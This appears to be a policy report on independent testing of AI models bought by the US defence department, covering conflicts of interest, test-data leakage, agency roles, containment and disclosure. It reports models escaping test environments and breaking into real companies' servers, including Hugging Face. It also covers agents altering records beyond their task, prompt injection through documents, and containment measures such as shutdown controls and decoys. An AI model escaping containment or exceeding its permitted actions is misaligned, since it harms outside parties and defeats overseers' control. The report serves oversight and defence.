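US procurement officials and GAO recognise three kinds of organisational conflict of interest. Impaired objectivity arises when a firm would have to judge its own products or those of an affiliate. Biased ground rules arise when a firm helps write the requirements for a competition it then enters. Unequal access to information arises when a firm's work on one contract gives it non-public knowledge that would help it win another. A company that wrote the DoD's tests for a planning assistant, saw rivals' results and then bid to supply the assistant could have all three conflicts.

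Contracting officers can exclude a firm that has a conflict of interest, bar it from later purchases, or require it to keep the staff on the two projects apart. If the government's need for the firm outweighs the risk from the conflict, the officers can ask the head of the agency, or a senior official acting for the head, to waive the rules.

Congress set stricter rules for major weapons. Section 4171 of Title 10, one of the laws behind the DoD's testing manual, bars a system's contractor from helping to conduct its operational tests, except for staff who would also support the system in combat. It also restricts DOT&E from hiring advisers to help test a system they have worked on. The ban on contractor staff is unlikely to cover a chatbot subscription, which is not a major weapon programme. The ordinary conflict-of-interest rules don't automatically cover an other transaction agreement either,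 so officials have to negotiate equivalent terms themselves.

The simplest contract term bars a firm from building and testing the same system. For example, the firm that writes tests for an intelligence office's translation tool could not also supply the tool. A broader ban would give more protection but would deter good testers, because a company that hopes for $10 million a year in defence sales will not give them up for a $500,000 testing contract. A ban limited to one office and one kind of product, for perhaps two years, would remove the most direct conflict, and more firms would accept it.

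Bidders should also disclose their owners, their main customers and any models they sell. Meta invested in Scale after Scale had won its contract, so one declaration at the start is not enough. The agency needs prompt notice of any change and the right to take back its test data. Even if the firm deletes its copies when asked, its staff may remember the tasks, so the agency may also need to replace the most important ones.

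Independence also depends on testing the product that troops will use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed to a 2025 incident in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler. She blamed it on the company's change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's question. An outside test of the old version would not have revealed the problem. The contract therefore needs to require the developer to report changes to the system prompt as well as new versions of the model, so that the tester can run the tests again.

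### Keeping the test data in government hands

The DoD's manual on operational testing, DoDM 5000.101, protects test data more directly. Under the manual, independent test data shares no items with the data used to develop the system and "will not be shared with the developers". Operational testers "must withhold and reserve" it. Courtney attributes to the manual a longer passage about data independent of the contractor's training data. That wording is not in the manual, though the principle is the same.

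Leaking even part of a test can have a large effect on the results. In the earlier example, a model that would normally get 84% of the 400 port-report tasks right would score 88% if its developer had seen 100 of them and trained it to answer those correctly. That four-point rise is as large as the gap the office was trying to measure between two competing models.

The agency can check for leaked test answers by recording which tasks outsiders have seen. If it picked 100 of its 400 tasks at random to share, a model that was not exposed to the answers should score about the same on those 100 as on the other 300. A model that scores 100% on the shared tasks and 84% on the rest was almost certainly exposed to the answers.

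The manual's rule leaves a gap because it bars developers from the independent data but does not mention testers with ties to them. Programme managers must also appoint a "trusted agent" to help create and maintain the test data, but the manual's glossary does not define the term or rule out a contractor. When the DoD extends the manual to generative AI, it could close the gap by barring any firm that a developer partly owns from holding the independent data.

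Even a perfectly worded rule might be waived. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that do not come from statute, according to Courtney. The board could apparently waive a rule in a DoD manual, but not section 4171, which is statute. No public case shows the board waiving the rule on test data, but a programme that is already late would have a reason to ask for a waiver.

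To be sure that test and training data do not overlap, testers need to see the training data. Under the manual, the programme manager is expected to get them access, but commercial developers of language models may refuse because the data is among their most valuable secrets. Testers then have to write tasks that have never been public. But if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer receives the questions once the test begins. The agency should run its most sensitive tasks on a copy of the model in an environment it controls. If it cannot, it should forbid the developer to keep the questions and expect to replace them regularly.

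Even when the government holds the data, some offices may not be able to use it. Courtney pointed out that the armed services label and store their data differently. The Navy, for example, may have to convert its own test data before using it to check an Army model. He recommended common standards for data cards, which describe how a data set was created and how to use it. A standard format would also make it easier to move test data between contractors.

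### Using more than one tester

Hiring two firms to test the same model separately lets the agency check each firm's work against the other's and roughly estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose firm A finds 40 faults, firm B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Firm A found 12 of B's 30 faults, or 40%. If A is equally good at finding any fault, its 40 faults are about 40% of the total, so the model has about 100. Together the firms found 58, so about 42 remain.

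| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 12 | 28 |
| Missed by A | 18 | about 42 |

This method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the firms work independently. In practice, some faults are obvious and both firms will find them, so the estimate will be too low and the agency should treat 42 as closer to a minimum.

The same comparison can reveal a biased tester. Suppose A normally finds about 40% of the faults B finds in other companies' models, but reports only three of the 30 faults B finds in a model made by A's part-owner. Chance alone would produce a result that low about once in 3,000 tries. The explanation might be innocent, for example if A's methods do not suit that model, but the agency would have good reason to ask for A's records.

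Two full tests cost about twice as much as one. The agency could instead have the second firm repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the work, without telling the first firm which fifth. This would give a worse estimate of the undetected faults, but it would still discourage careless or generous marking. The two firms also need different owners and, ideally, different methods, since testers that use the same library of attacks will miss the same faults.

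### The shortage of qualified testers

Critics of strict independence rules usually argue that the few firms able to test advanced AI already work in the AI market. A good tester needs engineers who understand how models fail, and the best way to learn that is to build or train models. For secret work, it also needs staff with security clearances. If the DoD excluded every company that sells AI or works for a developer, it might have to hire people who could run a test but not recognise a subtle failure.

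This objection is serious when the work requires knowledge of how models behave internally, but weaker for other kinds of testing. The medical exercise relied on clinicians, and anyone with an internet connection and a good idea could take part in the bias bounty. The DoD's 2022 testing list included 79 vendors, so many firms were willing to do the work, though they may not all have been capable.

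A firm without commercial clients would not necessarily be more independent either, because it would depend on defence contracts. It might hesitate to criticise a system that its only customer was eager to adopt, whereas a tester with many clients could more easily risk losing one.

It therefore makes sense to employ experts with conflicts of interest where others can check their work. A company that sells models could help to design the port tasks and suggest ways of attacking a model, while government staff kept control of the secret tasks and the pass mark. If the office lacks the staff to mark the answers, a university or a second firm could mark them without knowing which model wrote each one. How strict the office is should also depend on how the model will be used. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental projects may not need formal testing, but considered it essential for the DoD's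 2025 deals with four AI companies because the department linked those deals to critical national security problems.

Congress gave the department an opportunity to set such rules in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which required a team to draw up a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney's summary of that requirement does not mention who may carry out the tests.

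### When a test reaches a real company

An independent tester can still run a dangerous test. In 2026, AI models reached real companies during tests arranged by Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI systems. For a defence agency, the incidents raise the questions of how to keep a model inside a test and who pays if it gets out.

A model in a hacking test needs something to attack and may need to download software, so simply disconnecting it from the internet is not enough. The safest arrangement is a closed network with invented companies and local copies of any software the model is likely to need. The companies' web addresses should end in a suffix that nobody can register, such as ".test", because an invented name can turn out to belong to a real business. The network should block every outside connection unless a named person has approved it.

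Before the model starts, someone from outside the testing firm should try to reach the internet from inside the test. Staff should repeat the check after any change to the set-up, since one wrong setting can open a route to the internet. A monitoring system should stop the run automatically if the model contacts an unapproved address. Someone must also be on duty who can shut the test down without permission from the testing firm or the developer.

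The contract must say who is responsible for what. The tester usually builds the environment, the developer supplies the model, and the agency asks for the test and may have insisted on a realistic connection, so each could blame the others if something goes wrong. The agency can avoid much of this by stating who configures the network, who checks it, and who approves each exception.

Limits on liability need particular care because they bind only the parties that signed the contract. If a tester's contract limits its liability to $500,000 per accident and a model does $3 million of damage to a real company, that company can still try to recover the full amount in court, which could bankrupt a small testing firm. The agency cannot promise to cover everything, because US law generally prevents agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. It can require insurance, but insurers may charge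 a lot for a risk this new, which would again favour large companies over small independent ones.

When a test goes wrong, the agency also has to find out what happened. A tester that made a mistake has a reason to describe it as minor, and so does a developer whose model went further than expected. Logs should therefore go straight to a government system that neither can edit. The contract should set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for telling the agency about any contact with an outside system, and state who will warn the company affected. The warning is especially urgent in a military test, because a foreign company that traces an intrusion to a Pentagon contractor could easily take it for a deliberate American attack.

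## Using the results and tools of civilian institutes and allies

A defence office may not need to hire a tester if another part of government has already tested the same model. It can ask for the results, borrow the software or send experts to join the testing. US law lets the DoD use other agencies' assessments, so one test can serve many offices. A public institute also has no rival model to sell. But it chooses its tests for its own purposes, which may have little to do with a particular military unit's needs.

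The main US body of this kind is CAISI. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but most documents about its work use the older name.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

Five developers have signed testing agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and later renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer now takes part, though none of these announcements mentions Meta.

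The agreements let CAISI test models before and after their public release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary chatbot may refuse to help write malware, so testers cannot tell whether it is able to. With the safeguards off, they can measure what someone who stole the model might do with it. A defence office cannot run this test with an ordinary subscription.

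Evaluators from across government, including defence agencies, may join the tests, some of which can run in classified environments. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The CDAO and the National Security Agency (NSA), the DoD's signals intelligence and cyber agency, were among the taskforce's first members in 2024. An office that sends an expert can see how the testers set up the model and ask for extra tasks, which it could not do with only a written summary.

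All of this depends on the developers' consent. If a company refuses, CAISI can test only what the public can use or download. It tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way and published the security weaknesses it found. CAISI also faces a milder version of the commercial tester's problem, since a harsh report could make a company slower to send its next model. No public case shows CAISI softening a result for this reason.

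CAISI had no permanent basis in law when the last three companies signed, and it has been unstable since. The administration forced out director Collin Burns after four days in April. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Forty evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026 is about 23 a year, so the budget allows less than $450,000 for each, even if the centre did nothing else. Other agencies' staff may have covered some of the cost.

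In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings, so a defence office has to ask for them. It should ask for the result of each task as well as the summary, because it can check the task results itself and a change of management would not affect them.

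### The NSA's separate role

CAISI is no longer the only government body testing commercial models. Its June 2025 mandate was to lead unclassified evaluations and work closely with the DoD and the intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that by May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models.

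President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the NSA the larger role. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and must first consult several named officials, none of them from the Commerce Department.

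Developers can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. But Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the NSA can assess a model without its developer's agreement and need not tell the developer the result.

Early access could help the DoD meet Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days of public release. If the NSA or CAISI finishes its tests before release, a defence office can spend the whole 30 days on its own mission tests. It is unclear whether this happens in practice. The White House finalised its framework for the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to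 all the models, but he did not name any company that had provided an unreleased one.

The scheme also leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House told developers this on the same day that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. The omission matters to the armed forces because open-weight models are among the easiest to run on isolated networks. CAISI can still test them after release.

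Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, act as outside assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on government sponsors, which makes them less independent of the agency whose judgement they would check than of the AI companies. Hegseth's 2025 order, for instance, halted the Institute's work on test data.

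One agency's access to a model may not extend to others, and it can also be lost. In April the NSA and CAISI could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had held back because of its hacking ability, but CISA could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Parts of the NSA later temporarily lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, during an export control dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An office that relied on the NSA's results could not have repeated a test during that time.

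### What CAISI gets from industry

A defence agency that uses CAISI still relies indirectly on private firms, because CAISI relies on them too. In February 2026 NIST asked which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI, running them on their own computers and returning the answers. Few public bodies can run every new model themselves, because a model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, far more than a single chip holds.

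NIST wanted hosts that could set up a new model quickly, handle sudden increases in use and show that they were running it accurately. Accuracy matters because some hosts store a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, which may lower the model's score through no fault of its developer. NIST also specified that hosts should not keep the data from the tests, according to Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk. A host that kept the questions could leak them to a developer, perhaps one of its own customers. Replies were due by 10 March, and NIST expected to ask for quotations that month and possibly make an award by the end of June.

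CAISI also needs firms to help write its tests. In August 2025 NIST chose five organisations to develop benchmarks of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology: Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Their agreements had a combined ceiling of $3 million, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). Commercial databases can make it look as if Battelle won the whole sum, because the form has room for only one winner. The agreements ran for a year, with options for four more, and set the terms for later orders without committing NIST to buying anything. If NIST spent the full amount evenly across the five organisations and five years, each would receive $120,000 a year, enough to pay for a small expert team for part of the year.

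CAISI also signed a cooperative research agreement in February 2025 with Scale AI, which wrote language-model tests for the CDAO. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but not money. The first product was a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, released on 28 October 2026. It has 600 questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. The government chose the subject, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had tested about 30 models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on the best score is about four points, so the gap between the best models and the typical one is unlikely to be due to chance.

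The models also answered most of the questions they had marked as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale says the questions are held out, but it has already tested about 30 models on them, some probably on the developers' own servers. Meta also owns a large stake in Scale. CAISI would therefore be safer controlling the questions itself. Scale's head of policy said the company could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields. That would be useful to the government and good business for Scale, which may explain why it was willing to build the first one without federal money.

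A more promising idea for secret tests is to hide the company's model from the agency and the agency's questions from the company. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. If the methods work, a defence agency could use them to test a company's model. Neither CAISI nor OpenMined has published results that show how close the methods are to working.

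### NIST's evaluation platform

An office can have models tested on its own task without hiring a firm through the AI Technology Evaluation, the July 2026 scheme in which NIST runs developers' models on unpublished data. Kelley said the platform covers only selected areas, so an office could not expect NIST to accept every task.

NIST has compared face-recognition products since 2000. In later rounds, developers have submitted software for NIST to run on photographs that the developers never see.

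For the port task, an intelligence office could not send its real reports because they are classified. It could instead write 400 similar ones from commercial shipping records and news stories, with the same kinds of spelling mistakes and contradictions. The scores would show which models can follow ships through messy reports, and the office would have little work to do beyond the writing. It should then run its secret tasks on only the best few models. It also shouldn't reuse the unclassified set for long, since every round gives developers a better idea of what the tasks are like, even if they never see one.

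### Britain

Britain's main civilian tester is the AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry. Its best-known tool is Inspect, an evaluation harness that it released as open-source software in May 2024. A user supplies a data set, a "solver" that sets how the model tackles each task, and a "scorer" that marks the answer. For the port job, the data set would hold the reports and the correct lists of ships, the solver would send the model thirty reports at a time, and the scorer would compare the two lists. Inspect saves a record of each attempt, which an office needs for a paired comparison of two models.

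Inspect connects to many developers' models and to models on the user's own machines, so it covers much of what DIU wanted from the interface, engine and scoring system in MYSTIC DEPOT. The licence allows military use. Anyone can read and change the code, so an agency would not have to negotiate for the right to examine the scoring rules, which is one of the hardest points to settle with a vendor. The agency would still have to obtain security approval, carry updates onto closed networks and build a simulator for bad connections. It would also need its own engineers or a support contract, because nobody is obliged to fix faults by a certain date. An agency that buys a commercial harness could still use Inspect for the yearly cross-check on a tenth of its tasks.

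British security agencies also seem to get access through the institute. The NSA's British counterparts have said they could use Mythos through it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Access varied by agency in the United States that spring. A single route is simpler for the developer and avoids arguments over who tests what, but if it closes, every agency loses access at once.

The Ministry of Defence, not the institute, sets the rules for what AI British troops may use. It published them in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The rules cover a system from planning to use and require senior officers to take responsibility for AI. A team could cite the institute's results as evidence, but it would presumably still have to show why a test of a general chatbot is relevant to its own system.

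The ministry also gets technical help from industry through its research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Dstl often uses framework agreements, in which a lead company passes work to a wider group of suppliers. One of these, Serapis, covers research on intelligence and command systems. A small testing firm can join without negotiating its own contract with the ministry. But the lead company influences who gets each task and may sell AI itself, so Dstl has to watch for the same conflicts of interest that arise in American contracts.

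### What carries over to military use

Civilian test results are most useful to defence agencies when civilian and military users face the same danger. If a model follows hostile instructions hidden in a document during a civilian test, it will probably do so in a military office too, and the office can reject it without repeating the test. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the model is safe for military use, because a foreign intelligence service that knows what military reports look like may write attacks that CAISI never tried.

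An office can use civilian results to shorten its list of models. If trials with analysts take 200 hours per model, testing ten models would take 2,000 hours. Eliminating seven with civilian tests and a quick run of the port tasks would cut the trials to 600 hours. The office should eliminate models only for failures that matter to its work, or it may lose the best one.

A bad result in a civilian test can be a good one for a military unit. In a civilian chemistry test, a model that answers a question about a toxic compound may look unsafe, but a unit that protects troops from chemical weapons needs that answer and would count a refusal as a failure. The version tested may also have different safeguards from the one the unit buys. CAISI may have tested the model with its safeguards removed, while the commercial version refuses such questions.

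Classified data creates a similar gap because the version CAISI tested may not be the one on a top-secret network, even though its agreements allow classified testing. Congress partly addressed this in its fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards for public models hosted in classified settings, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Until an office can confirm that the version and settings match its own, it should treat a civilian score as a prediction that needs checking.

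Tests under military operating conditions are the hardest to borrow from civilian institutes, which generally test models over a good connection and without time pressure. Agents make the problem worse. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods might check only that an agent had booked the right flight, and miss a serious mistake along the way. A military agent updating a supply list could likewise reach the right total after changing records it should not have touched. For now, a defence office has to design most tests of agents and operating conditions itself.

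Advice on running tests safely needs less adapting. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks out of its limits during training or testing. The practices include checking monitors and shutdown controls before restarting an agent, and planting decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A defence agency could write the practices into a tester's contract almost unchanged.

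An office can also measure how well civilian scores predict its own by running its port tasks on every model that has a civilian score. It would then calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order and -1 if the order is reversed. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.7 would turn up by chance more than one time in twenty, so the office would need to test more models before relying on the civilian ranking. If the correlation stays low, the civilian scores may still help to rule out unsafe models, but the office should not use them to choose between the rest.

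## Deciding what to publish, what to share with vendors and what to withhold

A defence office has to decide who else may see its notices to industry, the bids it receives, the testing software, the test questions and the test results, including any from a civilian institute.

In the United States, anyone can ask for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency has to release them unless an exemption applies. Four exemptions come up most often here:

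- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers material that another law protects.
- Exemption 4 covers firms' trade secrets and confidential business information.
- Exemption 5 covers communications inside government, such as drafts and legal advice.

Contracts also limit what an agency can release, because a firm may agree to deliver a tool or report only if the agency keeps parts of it private.

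### The case for secrecy

Test questions lose their value when developers see them. If the office in the port example published its 400 tasks, AI companies would probably collect them along with the other text they gather in bulk from the web for training. The scores could then become meaningless without anyone cheating, and the office would have to spend another 1,600 hours writing new tasks.

Test questions also reveal their writers' priorities. A foreign navy that read the 400 tasks would learn which ports the office watches, which reports it relies on and which tricks its analysts already know, such as a ship leaving port under another ship's name.

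Scores can be just as useful to an enemy. Suppose a program that spots trucks in drone video finds 95% of those in the open and 60% of those under netting. An enemy who reads these scores can cover its trucks with netting, and the program will then miss 40% of them instead of 5%. Adversaries could also use AI to combine many seemingly harmless figures into a profile. A DoD official gave this as the reason for taking DOT&E's annual reports offline. The worry is reasonable, but it could justify withholding almost anything.

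Failures are even more sensitive, because a red team's record of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions for repeating it. Isolated networks also receive updates late, so an attack may still work there after civilian customers have the fix.

Finally, firms withhold information they cannot protect. A small testing company's only valuable asset may be its scoring method, and if the company expects rivals to read its bid, it will describe the method vaguely or not bid. In a voluntary scheme, such as the government's early access to new models, a developer that fears publication can stay out, and the agency would then learn less than if it had promised secrecy.

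### The case for openness

Secrecy also makes mistakes in testing tools harder to find. If an agency publishes a test harness's scoring rules, an outside statistician could spot an error such as leaving timeouts out of the score. Government reviewers could spot it too, but they are few, and some of them work for the office that chose the tool.

Developers need to know about a flaw to fix it, so an agency that does not report one may be leaving it in a product that its own staff use.

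The *Complaint* (2026) by the non-profit group Protect Democracy, in a lawsuit over the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, contrasts the framework's secrecy with the information published about an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. On the same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 records of the models' activity. Because the government's framework is secret, testers working to prevent a repeat cannot find out whether the government checks new models for the same behaviour.

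The comparison is useful but favours openness a little too much. OpenAI invited the two groups in, so the disclosure happened on its terms. The disclosure also concerned an accident on civilian systems, which is easier to discuss in public than a weakness in a targeting tool.

### Criticism of the 2025 awards

The public also has an interest in knowing whether testing took place at all, but the DoD's deals with four AI companies showed how hard that can be to find out. In July 2025 the CDAO announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support.

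A reporter then asked the CDAO whether anyone had checked before the awards that the models were safe for military use. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defence official replied that the DoD would assess the models' opportunities and risks during the prototype work and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to elaborate.

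Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the JAIC, called this a missed opportunity. He thought the official should have said plainly, without giving sensitive details, that the CDAO was working with the companies to understand their testing and red-teaming. When he ran the JAIC, he refused to discuss such details but still felt he owed the public an account of its testing.

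Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because the government can do much more with a model if it has them. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and pointed instead to its safety testing, an international certification and its rankings on public tests. The other three companies did not reply.

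Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the CDAO had spent on the four deals, and that even an experiment is risky without some testing first. If the DoD trains a commercial model further on critical military data, for example, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. She also warned that small errors in routine office work could build up until they affected military decisions and harmed civilians.

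The official's reply does not show that the CDAO skipped testing. The contracts were for prototypes and set a maximum value rather than a fixed purchase, so testing the models after signing and before wider use would have been reasonable. But the reply was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the CDAO planned to do this. The official could have made that clear in one more sentence without giving technical detail.

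More about the awards became public only fourteen months later, when The Intercept published what it had obtained by suing under FOIA. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted. Under the contracts, the companies were to hold "risk forecasting" exercises to predict the dangers of their own future products. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had emphasised risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race.

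A developer knows more about its next model than anyone else, so it makes sense for the DoD to ask the developer. The conflict of interest becomes serious if nobody independent checks the answer, and The Intercept did not report any provision for such a check.

### Notices, bids and contracts

A public notice has to be fairly open so that firms can respond to it. Small companies benefit most from this openness because they have fewer contacts inside the Pentagon. A foreign intelligence service reading the MYSTIC DEPOT notice, as DefenseScoop reported it, would learn that the DoD lacked a standard tool and worried about hostile prompts and bad connections, but not which attacks or connection speeds worried it most.

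Firms want much more secrecy for their bids. The Defense Innovation Unit gives them standard wording, called a restrictive legend, to put on the cover and on each sensitive page. Under the legend, the government may use the marked pages only to judge the bid, and may show them to outsiders only if they are helping to judge it. The government may still use the same information if it gets it from another source without restrictions. If the firm wins, the agreement it signs sets the government's rights instead.

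Several laws protect confidential information in the bids that firms send to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). Federal employees can be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act for revealing it. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets DIU refuse requests for it, and a 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a firm before releasing it so that the firm can object. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that business information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to protect it. DIU makes that promise to every bidder, so a journalist has little chance of obtaining a bid.

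This protects firms well, but it can keep useful evidence from other buyers. If a firm admits in its bid that its harness has never run on an isolated network, DIU needs the firm's consent to pass that page to an Army office considering the same product. DIU could ask every bidder for permission to share test results within government, and take any refusal into account when choosing among them.

A firm that submits a bid to DIU consents to review by advisers from outside government, who must sign confidentiality agreements. DIU bars the support contractors who handle bids from doing DIU-sponsored technical research, but the rules don't similarly ban them from working for a bidder's commercial rivals. A firm with one valuable idea can ask the advisers to sign a separate agreement with it. If DIU rejects the bid, the firm has five days to ask for proof that DIU has destroyed all copies except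 the original, which it keeps.

Signed contracts are less open than notices, and the parts about testing can be among the hardest to see. One document released to The Intercept described a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as national security models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they rarely decline a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of whether this was ever agreed. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase in a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The DoD said the phrase was in no active contract with OpenAI.

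The February 2026 version of the contract, which covers classified networks, has the same heading, but the DoD blacked out all the text beneath it, along with an entire section on system oversight. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral party, but the documents came from the government. The DoD could probably reveal who does the testing and who judges the results without describing the national security problems the tests involve.

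### Open software, closed questions

Testing software is the easiest item to publish, because the most sensitive material is usually in the test questions. Vendors may still want to keep their code private, and whether the agency can publish it then depends on the data rights it negotiated. The CDAO has partly avoided that problem with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of AI testing tools.

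In November 2022 the CDAO asked industry for JATIC software to test programs that classify images and detect objects in them, according to Bennet's *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (2022). The CDAO's slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), mark three of the tools they list as existing open-source software. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences. Armory, from TwoSix Tech, tests attacks and defences on a large scale. Kitware's XAI Toolkit produces maps of which parts of a picture influenced a program's answer. The slides do not mark Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit this way, but Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* now describes it as open source too.

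The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters pictures to imitate realistic changes in conditions. A tester could use it to find how blurry a picture can get before a truck-spotting program starts to fail. Kitware has been exploring how to combine its two tools, so that a map of which parts of the picture influence the program helps to explain the failure. The map might show that the program had been responding to the road all along. A university could run the same test on its own photographs and report any bugs in the toolkit, and a vendor could use it to practise before the official test. Neither would need to see the DoD's pictures.

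JATIC is only partly open, however. MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* names a proprietary platform, Onyx, that supports the programme. The company says it built Onyx entirely on open-source technology and that users keep full data rights. Some of the open tools existed before the DoD adopted them, so part of its contribution has been paying for their upkeep. Kitware received $2.2 million for a year's further work on its two toolkits.

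This approach works less well for language models, which were outside JATIC's original scope. A program that sends hostile prompts to a chatbot is harmless on its own, but a red team also needs a library of prompts that work. An agency could publish the program and withhold the library, as it would the test questions.

Under the 2025 contracts, all four companies could receive sensitive material that might include "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". The companies cannot do much to improve their models on military work without examples. The DoD manual has a rule on withholding independent test data, but it also provides for a shared test set, so the contracts are consistent with it if the DoD hands over only practice material. It is not public which data sets, if any, the DoD has shared. An office should label each set as practice or sealed before any company sees it, because a set cannot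 be sealed again afterwards.

Officials can also classify the questions, as they have in the government's reviews of how well new models can hack. The standards for those reviews were still secret in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Classification gives the strongest legal protection, but a developer without cleared staff cannot tell why its model fell above or below the threshold.

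### How much to reveal about scores

Developers like to advertise good scores and withhold bad ones. The office that bought the model may not want to admit that it chose the second-best. Rival firms, Congress and the public want to see both the good and the bad scores.

The biggest current dispute is over the White House review framework. CBS News reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results, or even confirm that a company had taken part. OpenAI, the company with the most to gain from announcing its review, made it public when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

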